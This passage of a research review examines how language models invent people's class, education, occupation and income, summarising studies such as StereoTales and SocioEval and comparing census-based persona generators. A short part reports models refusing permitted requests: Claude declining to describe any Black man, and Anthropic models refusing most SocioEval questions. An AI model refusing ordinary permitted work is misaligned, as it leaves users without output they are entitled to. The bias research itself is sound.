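In both models, gender was much more strongly linked to the kind of job than to the level of education. The links with ethnicity were far stronger in GPT-5 than in the older model. Cao and colleagues did not compare the profiles with a real population, in which these attributes are also linked, so their scores can't be used to tell how much of the association is exaggerated. None of these newer studies compares the racial makeup of occupations with labour statistics either, so it is unclear whether newer models still leave Black workers out of most occupations.

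## What do models assume about social class?

Language models tend to give characters little schooling when the prompt makes them poor or manual workers. In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) found both links in all 23 models they tested, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models differ much more in which characters they make rich or poor.

### What models add to a character

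Le Jeune and colleagues collected about 650,000 stories written by language models in ten languages, each roughly 200 words long. Each prompt specified one trait of the main character, such as a low income or a manual job, and one of 36 situations, from a family dinner to an arrest, and left the other details to the model. Every model wrote 360 stories for each of 79 traits. Three smaller language models then labeled the character's traits in each story, and the researchers kept a trait only when at least two of them agreed on it.

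To find the traits that went together, the researchers calculated a ratio called lift:

lift = share with the added trait in one group / share with it in all the groups compared

For income, the researchers grouped characters by whether the prompt gave them a low, middle or high income. They kept a pair of traits if the link was statistically significant and the lift was at least 2. This is a demanding test. If the three income groups are equally large, low income is linked to little schooling only if little schooling is at least four times as common among low-income characters as it is, on average, in the other two groups. The test also can't detect links with traits that more than half of all characters share. If 60 percent of all characters live in cities, for example, a lift of 2 would require 120 percent of a group to live there.

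Lift resembles the ratio in the economists' stereotype formula, but both of its shares come from stories. A high lift therefore shows that a model links two traits strongly, but it doesn't show that the link is stronger than in real life.

Le Jeune and colleagues next asked 247 people in the United Kingdom to judge the pairs, with about eight people rating each one. Raters scored from 1 to 5 whether a pair reinforced a harmful stereotype, and also said whether they thought the pattern was frequent in real data. The researchers counted a pair as harmful if its median rating was at least 4. About 15 percent met that standard, and most of these involved education, professional field, employment or income.

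The table shows some of the pairs about class. "Little schooling" means no more than high school. The published lists don't include the lift of each pair, so the number of models is the best guide to how robust each link is.

| Trait in the prompt | Trait the models added | Models (of 23) | Average harm rating | Did most raters find it realistic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | Little schooling | 23 | 3.86 | Yes |
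| Manual or trade work | Little schooling | 23 | 3.75 | Yes |
| Unemployed | Homeless | 15 | 4.14 | Yes |
| Business, finance or law | Jewish | 12 | 3.71 | No |
| Rents a home | Insecure work | 10 | 4.00 | Yes |
| Low income | Immigrant | 6 | 4.00 | Yes |
| Farming | Illiterate | 5 | 4.62 | Yes |
| Manual or trade work | Illiterate | 5 | 4.14 | No majority |
| Manual or trade work | Unemployed | 4 | 3.86 | No |
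| Low income | Illiterate | 3 | 4.57 | No |
| Owns a home | High income | 23 | 1.71 | Yes |
| Master's degree or doctorate | Middle income | 17 | 1.67 | Yes |
| High income | Science or technology job | 11 | 1.50 | Yes |

People judged the two links between class and schooling that appear in every model to be both realistic and harmful. The links do exist, but asking people whether they are realistic or harmful could not show whether the stories exaggerate them.

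The votes on realism are also a rough measure. Most raters accepted that farmers are often illiterate but rejected the same idea about poor people. Each pair got about eight votes, so one or two people could have changed either result. The raters were British and 90 percent White, but the stories included some in Hindi, Arabic and Chinese, so the raters may have missed stereotypes that readers in other countries would recognise.

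Some pairs are less revealing than they look. All 23 models linked being able to read and write with having a master's degree or doctorate, but the comparison was with illiterate characters, who could hardly have a postgraduate degree. The link therefore doesn't show that the models turn every literate person into an academic.

Class stereotypes also differed between languages. The models linked rural life to illiteracy almost only in languages they associate with developing countries, but they linked administrative support jobs to women in all ten languages. In the English stories, Latin American immigrants often had little schooling.

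More capable models did not produce fewer harmful pairs. The number per model ranged from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash, and was slightly higher for models that placed higher in a public ranking. When the researchers asked the same 23 models to rate the pairs, the models' average ratings broadly followed the human ones. But the models rated stereotypes about education, employment and income as less harmful than people did, and stereotypes about gender as more harmful. These differences were small, at most about 0.3 points, but they suggest that models are unreliable at rating class stereotypes in their own writing.

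### How likely steps remove the exceptions

Exaggerated links between traits add up when a model generates a poor person one trait at a time, just as they do for a well-paid graduate. Suppose the model starts with little schooling, then adds a job, an income and a standard of living. A manual job makes a low income more likely, and a low income makes hardship more likely, such as falling behind with the rent.

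The table uses invented figures for 1,000 such people. In the reference population, 60 percent do manual work. Of the manual workers, 60 percent have low incomes, compared with 40 percent of the others. Hardship affects 60 percent of people with low incomes and 10 percent of those who earn more.

In the second population, the model exaggerates the links. Each typical step has a probability of 90 percent, only 10 percent of people in other jobs have low incomes, and nobody on a higher income suffers hardship. In the third, the model has the right probabilities but always generates the most likely value.

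| People with little schooling (invented) | Reference | Exaggerated links | Most likely value each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual job, low income, hardship | 216 | 729 | 1,000 |
| Manual job, low income, no hardship | 144 | 81 | 0 |
| Manual job, higher income, hardship | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Manual job, higher income, no hardship | 216 | 90 | 0 |
| Other job, low income, hardship | 96 | 9 | 0 |
| Other job, low income, no hardship | 64 | 1 | 0 |
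| Other job, higher income, hardship | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Other job, higher income, no hardship | 216 | 90 | 0 |

In the reference population of 1,000 people, each of the three steps towards hardship is more likely than not, but only 216 people take all three. Well-paid manual workers without hardship are just as common. Only 360 people suffer hardship, but a model that always picks the most likely step gives it to everyone, even if all the model's probabilities are correct.

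Drawing values at random avoids that extreme, but it doesn't correct exaggerated links. In the second population, 738 people suffer hardship, about twice the real number. The group that includes low-paid receptionists who get by shrinks from 64 people to 1, so a user who requested 100 personas would probably see none of them.

A reader who checks the personas one by one will find nothing wrong, because poor manual workers with little schooling do exist. Only a count of full combinations of traits would reveal which kinds of people are missing. Le Jeune and colleagues analysed only pairs of traits, but they have released all the traits recorded for each story, so others could do this count.

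One of their results may come from such a chain. Twelve models gave Christian characters little schooling. In English stories that indicated the character's origin, 37 percent of characters were from Latin America and 33 percent from North America. Le Jeune and colleagues suspect that the word "Christian" led the models to write about a working-class Latin American immigrant, and that the models gave that type of person little schooling. If so, the stereotype is more about immigrants and class than religion, but pairs of attributes alone can't confirm this.

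### Whom models make rich or poor

Stories that start with a poor character can't show how often a model would make someone poor on its own. Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025) tested this with four models from 2024 in *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*. They asked each model for a 200-word description of a person, followed by a list of traits that included an occupation and a class (lower, middle or upper). The prompt gave either a first name or a group, such as "a Hispanic man".

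GPT-4o-mini made nobody upper-class in 1,000 descriptions of people with common American names. About 170 would have been upper-class if the descriptions had matched the real share. The model made 29 percent of the men and 23 percent of the women lower-class, fairly close to the real share of about 30 percent.

The other models had different defaults. Llama 3.1 made about 98 percent of the named people middle-class. Cohere's Command R+ made 42 percent of the men and 32 percent of the women upper-class, and nobody lower-class. A user who switched models could therefore end up with few or no upper-class people, or with no lower-class people.

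The differences were even larger when the prompt stated a race. The table shows the upper-class share of the people each model described. Wang and colleagues publish effect sizes instead of the real shares, so those here are calculated from the effect sizes.

| Group in the prompt | Real share | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 | Command R+ | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 21% | 6% | 0% | 90% | Refused |
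| Black | 9% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 84% |
| Hispanic | 8% | 0% | 0% | 24% | 0% |
| Asian | 27% | 12% | 10% | 62% | 15% |
| No race stated | 17% | 0% | 0% | 82% | 8% |

Claude's figure for Black people covers only women, because Claude refused every request to describe a Black man. It described 21 of the 25 Black women as upper-class. When given typically Black names instead of a stated race, it described only 14 percent of people as upper-class and 12 percent as lower-class.

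Lower-class people were almost as rare in most models' output. The real lower-class share runs from about 24 percent for White and Asian people to about 45 percent for Black people. Across all the groups in the table, Claude and Llama generated no lower-class people, and Command R+ generated one.

GPT-4o-mini did generate poor people, but nearly all of them were Hispanic or Black. It made 19 of 50 Hispanic people and 7 of 50 Black people lower-class, but none of the White or Asian people. If real Americans were sampled in equal numbers from each group, more than a third of the poor would be White or Asian. The model clearly exaggerated a stereotype by turning a real difference between groups into an absolute one.

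When the prompt gave only names, GPT-4o-mini described 50 percent of people with typically Black names as lower-class, compared with 14 percent when the prompt stated that they were Black. For typically White names, the share was 44 percent, but this result is hard to interpret because the names were nearly exclusive to White babies in New York City. The models described about three quarters or more of the people with these names as Jewish, and Llama described 24 percent as rabbis.

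The researchers counted "upper-middle-class" as upper-class, which may have raised the upper-class share for Command R+ but can't explain why GPT-4o-mini generated so few upper-class people. They also used a temperature of 0.7 and a filter that drops the least likely tokens once the more likely ones add up to 90 percent probability. Both settings favour likely answers, and together they could remove a class from the results if the model gave it a probability of 8 percent. But if GPT-4o-mini had given the upper class its real share of 17 percent in a single choice, about 12 percent of the people it generated would still have been upper-class.

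The reference shares also depend on household income, while "lower-class" can refer to someone's upbringing or manners. GPT-4o-mini's answers suggest that this difference matters. Of the 500 men it described from their names, 464 were graphic designers, teachers, social workers, community organisers or software engineers. It made 147 of the 500 lower-class, so at least 111 lower-class men had one of those five jobs. Few of those men can have been called lower-class because they did manual work for a low income. The model varied the men's class but gave nearly all of them graduate jobs, which makes the link between occupation and class too weak.

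Wang and colleagues had no reference data for occupations, but some of their results are implausible for any population. Claude made 95 percent of men engineers when the prompt gave only their names. When the prompt stated a race, GPT-4o-mini made 92 percent of Asian people software engineers and 64 percent of Black people community organisers. Manual jobs were among the five most common occupations only for Hispanic people, 10 percent of whom were construction foremen and 4 percent mechanics.

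### Choosing between classes

Researchers have also tested class bias by asking models to judge people instead of inventing them. In an early large study, *Understanding Intrinsic Socioeconomic Biases in Large Language Models*, Arzaghi, Carichon and Farnadi (2024) built a dataset of one million English sentences to measure how models such as GPT-2, Llama 2 and Falcon link demographic groups with wealth and poverty. They found biases across the models, and stronger ones when a sentence combined several attributes, such as gender and race. The models could infer these attributes from a name alone.

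In *SocioEval*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) asked 13 newer models to choose directly between two people from different classes. In one prompt, the model chooses whom to hire for an important job with clients, judging only by first impressions of their clothes. In others, it chooses whom to blame or exclude. They wrote 40 such questions and filled each with six pairs drawn from the working, middle, upper-middle and upper classes, which gave 240 prompts per model and 3,120 responses in total.

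Two annotators classified each response. They counted it as biased if it favoured one class, repeated a stereotype or treated class as a sign of ability. They counted refusals as unbiased, along with answers that treated both people equally or criticised the question.

The share of biased responses ranged from 0.42 percent (one response) for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 33.75 percent for Mistral Small. It also depended heavily on the subject.

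| Subject of the question | Biased responses |
|---|---|
| Lifestyle and living standards | 25.13% |
| Urban and rural backgrounds | 21.39% |
| Etiquette and cultural taste | 14.36% |
| Education, skills and literacy | 2.31% |
| Crime | 0.26% |

The models rarely chose a class when asked about crime or education, where the prejudice is easy to recognise, but did so much more often when asked about clothes or food.

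Kumar and colleagues found the highest rate of bias, 18.92 percent, in choices between two neighbouring classes, the upper and upper-middle. The rate for upper against working class was 10.58 percent. These figures don't support their conclusion that bias is greatest between distant classes. Perhaps the models refuse less often when neither person is poor.

A model with a low score in this test may still generate people who fit class stereotypes. Anthropic's models refused more than 80 percent of the questions, and we can't tell from a refusal what kind of people a model would invent. A request for a story or persona doesn't present an unfair choice that the model could refuse to make, and the stereotype may appear only across hundreds of replies. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their questions may miss subtler bias in open-ended writing.

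Both studies tested Claude Haiku 4.5. It had the lowest rate of bias in SocioEval, at 1 response in 240. But in StereoTales, it gave low-income characters and manual workers little schooling, as every other model did, and it was one of the 15 models that linked unemployment with homelessness.

Models can favour poorer people in their decisions. *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2025) had four small open models, Qwen 2, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, decide on college applications from 30,000 artificial students. Llama rejected nearly everyone when it had to answer without an explanation. In the other three, applicants who qualified for a fee waiver, a sign of low family income, had about 1.9 to 5.9 times the odds of admission of similar applicants who didn't, even after the researchers accounted for academic performance. Gemma 2 favoured these applicants, but Gemma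 4, a later model from the same family, was one of the five in StereoTales that portrayed manual workers as illiterate.

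## Where do the mismatches come from?

The mismatches have several causes. Models have learned the real statistics only partly, and what they have learned shows less in the people they generate than in their answers to direct questions. Their training text mentions professionals far more often than labourers. Post-training then changes the output, sometimes in the opposite direction, and the wording and settings of a request change it too. Most of the detailed evidence is about gender, and it is unclear how much of it applies to education and income.

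### Do models know the statistics?

A model may not have learned how many graduates work as cleaners or how much electricians' pay varies. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) tested models on such figures from ten large US datasets, covering subjects such as work, education, health, household finances and crime. The 75 simpler tasks cover how one attribute varies with another, such as salary with age. The 94 harder tasks combine two to five attributes, such as the share of people with diabetes at a given age, education and income.

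The researchers put each question in two ways. One version asks about a person, such as whether someone aged 16 has ever used marijuana, and the researchers recorded the probability the model gave to each answer. The other asks for the probability itself, and the model chooses from a list of five-point bands. They then scored the answers with a formula based on the L1 distance from the real figures:

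score = 100 × (1 − model's error / error of an uninformed guess)

The uninformed guess gives every answer the same probability. For yes-or-no questions, it can also give the more common answer every time, if that comes closer to the truth. A model that does worse than the guess gets 0.

Suppose 25 percent of a group has some attribute. Guesses of 50 percent and 0 percent are both off by 25 points, so each scores 0. A guess of 35 percent is off by 10 points and scores 60.

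| Best average score | Simpler tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Question about a person | 22 | 17 |
| Question about the probability | 41 | 33 |

In the example above, a score of 41 would mean an error of about 15 points, and a score of 22 would mean an error of about 20.

The questions the models answered best included census questions about employment, education and income, and questions about sex and race by occupation. But none of the tasks covers which jobs graduates have or what each occupation pays. The census tasks break down schooling and salary only by sex, race and age.

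The gap between the two rows suggests that models have some knowledge that they do not use when they describe individual people. GPT-3.5 similarly stated the Black share of the US population almost correctly but generated far too many Black people in a sample. When a question is about one 16-year-old, "no" is the best single answer, and a model trained to answer correctly may give it nearly all the probability. That model would score 0 in the example above, even if it gave the rate as exactly 25 percent when asked. A low score in the first row can therefore come from modal generation as well as from ignorance. A request for a persona has the same form, because it also asks for one person.

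Part of the gap may come from the scoring, because the second version counts only the model's top choice while the first uses all its probabilities. Even the higher scores are poor. On 63 of the harder tasks, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did better than the open models, but giving each outcome's national rate for every group would have scored 46. If scores were measured from that baseline instead of from an uninformed guess, every model would score about zero. The models therefore had little useful knowledge of how rates differ between groups, and a link between two attributes consists of those differences. Web search didn't help GPT-4.1 on 11 tasks where it had scored 0. Both OpenAI models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

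In generated populations, the links between education, occupation and income are often too strong, and nearly every model gives too many people professional jobs. Ignorance alone would produce different errors. A model that had learned only the overall share of people in each job would give graduates and everyone else the same mix of jobs, so its links would be too weak. Random gaps in knowledge would also not skew nearly every model towards the same kind of job.

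### Text over-reports some jobs

People write about what they find interesting or important, so text is a distorted record of how common things are. Researchers call this reporting bias. For example, a novel about a law firm may include a dozen lawyers but no cleaners.

To estimate the size of this bias, Bian and colleagues counted how often occupations from each international group appear in Google Books.

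| Occupational group | Share of world employment | Share of job mentions in books |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 10.4% | 52.2% |
| Managers | 3.5% | 13.6% |
| Farming, forestry, fishing and elementary work | 40.2% | 1.7% |

The eight models generated roles that look much more like those in the books than those in the workforce. At most 6.4 percent of the generated roles were in farming and elementary work.

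Bian and colleagues acknowledge that this is a correlation. They use Google Books in place of the models' real training data, which companies rarely publish and which comes largely from the web. Counting mentions also doesn't measure how many people hold a job, since a patient's memoir may use the word "doctor" hundreds of times about one person. The totals depend, too, on which job titles the researchers chose to count.

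In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) examined the training text of the OLMo models, which the Allen Institute for AI publishes. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 documents and counted male and female words in the sentences that mention the job. Female words were more common for only 28 occupations. Homemaker had the highest share of female words, at about 85 percent.

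The researchers then had the base model continue sentences about a person in each job, such as one describing a typical day. The share of women in its output closely followed the training text but was usually somewhat lower. It was 7 percentage points lower in construction and 16 points lower in farming, fishing and forestry, but 3 points higher in cleaning. In this model, at least, training on text reproduced the link between gender and occupation and made it slightly stronger.

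The same process could strengthen the link between schooling and occupation if writers mention lawyers' degrees more often than waiters'. But Thaler and colleagues counted only gendered words, and apparently nobody has counted how often training text mentions a degree or a salary for people in each job.

If the mismatches came only from wrong proportions in the training text, training on text with the right proportions should help. Plečko and colleagues tried this on a small scale. They drew 2,500 people from a national survey of drug use, in their real proportions, and had a model write a short story about each. They did the same with a health survey, then trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B further on the stories.

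When the researchers asked for probabilities, Llama improved on six of the ten simpler drug-use tasks and Mistral on three. Neither improved on any of the 33 harder ones, and some scores on the health survey fell. The result shows that a small, accurate sample of stories isn't a quick remedy. It is only weak evidence about what better text could do at full scale, because a few thousand stories contain far less text than the trillions of tokens in a model's original training.

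### Jobs that are rare in the text

Some jobs are far more common in models' output than in any text researchers have examined. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) collected 20,000 stories from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. The prompts asked for a story and gave no other details. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51 percent of the stories and "keeper" in 48 percent.

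| Uses per million words | Generated stories | Published novels | Fiction on the web | Stories in post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeper | 1,495 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 |
| Clockmaker | 108 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Librarian | 68 | 5.3 | 5.9 | 11.5 |

The last two columns come from OLMo 3's training data. A model that reproduced the frequencies in its training text would very rarely write about a lighthouse keeper.

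Hamilton and Mimno trace the pattern to post-training, although they didn't test a base model. Eleven typical words, including "keeper" and the name Elias, appear in 3 percent of the stories in the first stage of OLMo's post-training data, but in 8 and 11 percent in the two later, much smaller stages. They suspect, but haven't tested, that training steers models away from the copyrighted characters and adult content in many of the other stories, leaving harmless stories like these.

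### What post-training changes

Gadhia and colleagues compared OLMo 3 7B at four points in its training to see where a gender imbalance arises. They started with the base model and tested it again after each of three further training stages, which used examples of good answers, then pairs of better and worse answers, and finally tasks whose answers software can check. At each point, the model wrote stories about people whose occupation was given in the prompt but whose gender was left open.

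The odds that the character was a woman were 2.31 times the base model's odds after the example answers, 2.77 times after the preference pairs and 3.14 times at the end of training. The table shows what these figures mean for jobs with different starting points.

| Women's share in the base model | After example answers | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 6% |
| 20% | 37% | 44% |
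| 50% | 70% | 76% |
| 90% | 95% | 97% |

The same change in the odds can make a mixed occupation mostly female and leave an almost entirely male one largely unchanged. The gap between jobs that start at 2 and 50 percent female grows from 48 percentage points to 70. This helps explain how a model can reverse the real majority in some jobs and still rank occupations in the conventional order.

The example answers don't account for the change. Female words such as "she" and "mother" occur in them only 7.7 percent more often than male words, and most mentions of occupations refer to men.

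The largest increase, from the base model to the first tuned version, is also the least certain. The researchers gave the base model the opening of a text to continue but gave the tuned versions an instruction, so some of the difference may come from the prompt. The three tuned versions received the same prompts, but the margins of error for their odds overlap.

Post-training does not account for the whole surplus of women either. OLMo 3's base model already generated too many women in nearly all the jobs Gadhia and colleagues considered, while the older OLMo base model generated too few in most jobs. The two models were trained on different text. The prompts also differed, because Gadhia and colleagues asked for missing details such as name, gender and ethnicity.

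Thaler and colleagues provide better evidence on preference training, because they used the same prompts before and after it. The table shows how many percentage points the share of women in each version's output was above or below their share in the original training text.

| Sector | Base model | After example answers | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life and social science | −5 | +32 | +52 |
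| Architecture and engineering | −7 | +21 | +51 |
| Management | −6 | +18 | +44 |
| Cleaning | +3 | +11 | +29 |
| Construction and mining | −7 | +5 | +10 |
| Installation and repair | −14 | −3 | +7 |

Women's share rose most in science, engineering and management and least in construction and repair. The commercial models in the persona audit had a similar pattern, generating too many women as engineers and biologists and too few as electricians and construction workers. Post-training is therefore a likely cause, though companies don't publish the data needed to check.

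A small difference in the preference data may have a large effect. Both the preferred and the rejected answers contained more male words than female ones, but the imbalance was 20.4 percent in the rejected answers and 12.8 percent in the preferred ones. Preference training raises the probability of whatever distinguishes preferred answers from rejected ones, so it can keep shifting the output toward female words until women are more common than in either set. The same mechanism might explain how a few thousand stories could lead a model to write so often about lighthouse keepers.

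Post-training doesn't seem to erase the statistics that models learned. On the harder tasks set by Plečko and colleagues, tuned models scored at least as well as their base models. Scores were only slightly lower for questions that mention sex or race, so efforts to prevent discrimination are unlikely to explain the poor results.

### Does post-training affect class?

Post-training could also make generated people more prosperous. Bian and colleagues found that the preferred answers in two datasets of human and automatic preferences were more positive in tone than the others. If texts about professionals are also more positive, training on such preferences could favour professional characters. InstructGPT, which had less of this training than the other models they tested, generated the most farm and elementary workers, though still far too few.

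Gadhia and colleagues found, however, that post-training lowered both sentiment and regard in the OLMo 3 stories. Sentiment is how positive the language is, and regard is how favourably a text portrays a person. These drops are evidence against a general drift towards happier and more admirable people, but they don't rule out a growing preference for professional jobs, because the researchers chose the occupations.

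The same sentiment and regard scores were each about half a standard deviation higher when the prompt gave the character a university degree, whatever the occupation. Regard was highest for teachers and lowest for mechanics, and the gap between them was about ten times the base model's gender gap. The analysis estimates one effect of education for all four versions of the model, so it can't show whether the education difference comes from the original text or from post-training.

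Post-training may also do less to hide class differences than gender differences. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, put work-related questions to two sizes of Gemma 2 and to Llama 3 8B, and added a sentence about the user. They used the models' internal activity to score how much expertise the model attributed to that user, and also measured the reading level of the answers.

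Gender and race affected the internal score but had little effect on the reading level. The user's income affected the reading level in all three models. Gemma 2 9B gave low-income users a high internal score, so the effect of income on that score was not a simple prejudice against poor people. The differences in reading level generally shrank when the prompt also named the user's occupation. The experiment concerns users rather than invented people, but it fits the finding in StereoTales that models rate stereotypes about income and education as less harmful than people do.

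### What the request changes

A general instruction to be realistic doesn't correct the mix of jobs. Bian and colleagues told their models to generate "ordinary, common, diverse" roles that followed real social distributions, but farm workers and people in elementary occupations remained rare.

The occupations a model generates can depend on the kind of text a user requests. Models wrote about lighthouse keepers, clockmakers and fishermen when Hamilton and Mimno asked for a story, but more often produced software engineers, product managers and teachers when Bian and colleagues asked for a social role. The studies used different models, but the contrast suggests that a model has a different set of typical people for each kind of text.

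Extra details don't necessarily change these defaults. In *The Personality Trap* (2026), models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned answers to a personality test into personas. The personas' average age was 28 to 32, and most lived in large US cities. Making the personality traits extreme hardly changed their occupations. A population of thirty-year-olds would lack most of the pay differences that come with experience.

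Smaller changes in wording had little effect in the older OLMo models. Thaler and colleagues used neutral, positive and negative prompts with four sampling settings. Together, prompt type and sampling settings explained less than 3 percent of the variation in women's share.

Temperature had a clearer effect in OLMo 3. When Gadhia and colleagues raised it from 0.2 to 1.0, the odds of a female character fell by about 60 percent. If 80 percent of the characters in a job were women at 0.2, about 61 percent would be women at 1.0. Thaler and colleagues compared only 0.7 with 1.0, which may be why they found such a small effect.

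A low temperature produces modal generation because of how the software adjusts probabilities. It raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 100 percent. The table applies this to the graduates in the invented population, where the link between education and job is too strong, and assumes that a single choice determines the job.

| Graduates (invented) | Professional jobs | Office jobs | Manual jobs |
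|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 60.0% | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| Generated, temperature 0.5 | 98.6% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Generated, temperature 1 | 87.7% | 10.1% | 2.2% |
| Generated, temperature 2 | 66.8% | 22.7% | 10.6% |

A temperature of 2 brings the jobs much closer to the reference, but only because the original probabilities were too extreme. It would also flatten accurate probabilities. If a model correctly puts women's share of a job at 2 percent, a temperature of 2 would raise it to 12.5 percent. Unlikely words would also become more common throughout the text, which tends to make the writing incoherent.

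Generating one person per request, as van der Linden and colleagues did, prevents a model from balancing its output, but it doesn't cause the imbalance. If a model's probabilities were right, this method would produce a realistic workforce, just as drawing people one at a time from a census does. Asking for a batch doesn't guarantee balance either. When Cao and colleagues asked for twenty "diverse" profiles at a time, the models still put men and women in very different jobs. A fair test would send the same request to the same model, both one person at a time and in batches, but apparently nobody has published one for occupations.

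The effect of attribute order is also largely untested. The order of the options affects models' answers to multiple-choice questions, as the bias towards the answer labelled A shows. In the conversations that Bian and colleagues simulated, topics from the first few turns stayed more prominent than they do in human chats. Neither result shows whether a model generates more waiters with degrees when the job comes before the education. A researcher could test this by requesting the same three attributes in each of the six possible orders and comparing the joint distributions.

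### Which cause fits which mismatch?

| Mismatch | Likeliest cause | What the evidence covers |
|---|---|---|
| Too many professionals and managers | Reporting bias in text | Occupation, but only as a correlation |
| Too few women in manual work | Training text, and post-training that corrects it least there | Gender, mainly in one older model |
| Too many women in professional jobs | Post-training | Gender, in one family of models |
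| The same few characters again and again | Post-training and low temperature | Names and jobs in stories |
| Wrong differences between groups | Gaps in statistical knowledge | Mainly health and drug use |
| Education, occupation and income too closely linked | Probably text, made worse by modal generation | No direct test of the cause |

The last row depends most on evidence about gender. A base model learns to associate carpenters with men and lawyers with degrees in the same way, by predicting words, so it probably exaggerates both links. Gender is a weaker guide to the effects of post-training, because developers have worked for years to reduce gender and racial bias. The surplus of female engineers may be a side effect of that work. There is little sign that developers have tried as hard to make models generate graduates who wait tables or electricians who earn more than teachers. Post-training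 may therefore leave exaggerated class links largely unchanged, which would fit the StereoTales finding that all 23 models gave poor characters little schooling.

Researchers could test this with OLMo, because its training text and the versions from each stage of training are public. They could count how often people in each occupation have a degree in the text, then have every version generate people with an education, an occupation and an income. If the links were already too strong in the base model, the cause would be the text or how the model learned from it. If they became too strong only in later versions, the cause would be post-training.

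## Can the real relationships be restored, and should they be?

The safest way to get realistic links between education, occupation and income is to take them from real data and use the language model only for the writing. Even then, a generator can lose links that the data contain. Whether the links should be realistic depends on what the generated people are for.

### What invented attributes cost

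In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a model fills in more and more of each persona. They drew 1,000 people per US state from Census Bureau data, keeping the real combinations of age, sex, race and state. Language models then added more details.

| Type of persona | What the model added |
|---|---|
| Census details only | Nothing |
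| Objective table | Income, education, occupation and similar facts, chosen from census categories |
| Subjective table | The same facts, plus politics, leisure preferences and other personal details |
| Free description | A portrait in prose, with no fixed categories |

Six open models, including versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, generated about a million personas. The researchers then asked the models how each persona would vote in the 2016, 2020 and 2024 presidential elections.

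The personas with only census details came closest to the real election results. The more detail the models added, the further the simulated vote moved towards the Democrats. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the free descriptions and cast the votes, the Democratic candidate won every state in the simulated 2024 election, which the Republicans won in reality. The same shift appeared for 2016 and 2020, although those results were probably in the models' training data, and it remained when one model wrote the personas and another cast the votes. Yi-34B leaned strongly to the right, so the direction of the error depends on the model.

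Personas with more invented detail also made different consumer choices. They more often preferred an expensive, environmentally friendly car to a cheaper one, and the musical *La La Land* to the action film *Transformers*. Li and colleagues had no answers from real people to these questions, so they could show that the choices changed but not which were most accurate. A carmaker using these personas would still have reached different conclusions about demand depending on how much detail the model had invented.

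The experiment doesn't show which invented attribute changed the votes, because each step added several at once. The free descriptions were much more positive in tone, with many words such as "love", "proud" and "community" and little about hardship. Education may also have contributed. Models tend to generate too many graduates, and American graduates have voted Democratic more often than non-graduates in recent elections. Replacing only the invented education with real data would test this.

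More detail does not always make simulated people less realistic. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* that with more detailed profiles, simulated personality varied with age more as it does in human data. But the more detailed profiles were also more realistic, so the result doesn't show that invented detail helps by itself.

### Taking the links from census data

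The chip company NVIDIA publishes Nemotron-Personas, a collection of about 53 million personas covering seven countries. Meyer and Corneil, in *Designing Nemotron-Personas*, describe how NVIDIA makes them:

1. Software draws scores for five personality traits.
2. A statistical model draws age, education, occupation, marital status and location.
3. A language model adds skills, career goals and hobbies that fit these facts.
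4. A language model writes short descriptions of the person's work, health, finances and other parts of life.

The second step uses a probabilistic graphical model, which stores how some attributes depend on others. For example, it might draw a person's education level based on their age, and then an occupation based on both. NVIDIA builds it from census tables and other official data. The language model never chooses the occupation, so it can't make nearly every graduate a professional.

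The US edition has more than 560 occupations, according to NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas-USA* (2025). Only an extended version includes income bands, so the open dataset can't show whether pay follows schooling or occupation. A user who asks a language model to add the missing salaries is again relying on the model to reproduce the real relationships, which is the problem the census data were meant to solve.

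The links that the data do include also have problems. Bae (2026), in *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity*, compared the Korean edition's one million adults with official statistics. Age and sex matched almost exactly, though the share of people with a bachelor's degree was 7.1 percentage points too high. The link between field of study and occupation was far too weak, with a Cramér's V of 0.080, compared with 0.236 among real graduates.

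| Field of study | Real graduates in professional jobs | Generated graduates in professional jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 83.0% | 40.2% |
| Health and welfare | 79.5% | 44.3% |
| Information and communication technology | 65.3% | 25.9% |
| Engineering, manufacturing and construction | 53.1% | 29.7% |

The real figures come from a 2018 survey of university graduates, so we should expect some difference. But the gaps did not shrink when Bae looked only at generated graduates aged 23 to 26. Language models usually make such links too strong, whereas here a degree in education only weakly predicts whether someone teaches.

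According to NVIDIA's documentation for the Korean edition, sex, income, education and field of study affect occupation independently, without interactions. Bae connects the weak link to this assumption. That may not fully explain it, because a generator without interactions could still make an education degree raise the chance of a teaching job as much as it does in reality. The audit examined the finished personas, so it can't show where the link disappeared.

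Bae compared women's share of ten occupations in the US edition with census data. In five of them, the generated share was more than a fifth too low or more than a quarter too high. About half of the generated construction labourers were women, compared with about 4 percent of real ones. The French edition had no errors this large in six broader occupational groups, though broad groups can hide errors in single occupations.

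Even an accurate dataset goes out of date, because it stays fixed after release while the population changes (*Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, 2026). Official sources for the same date can also disagree, because a population register and a census count people differently.

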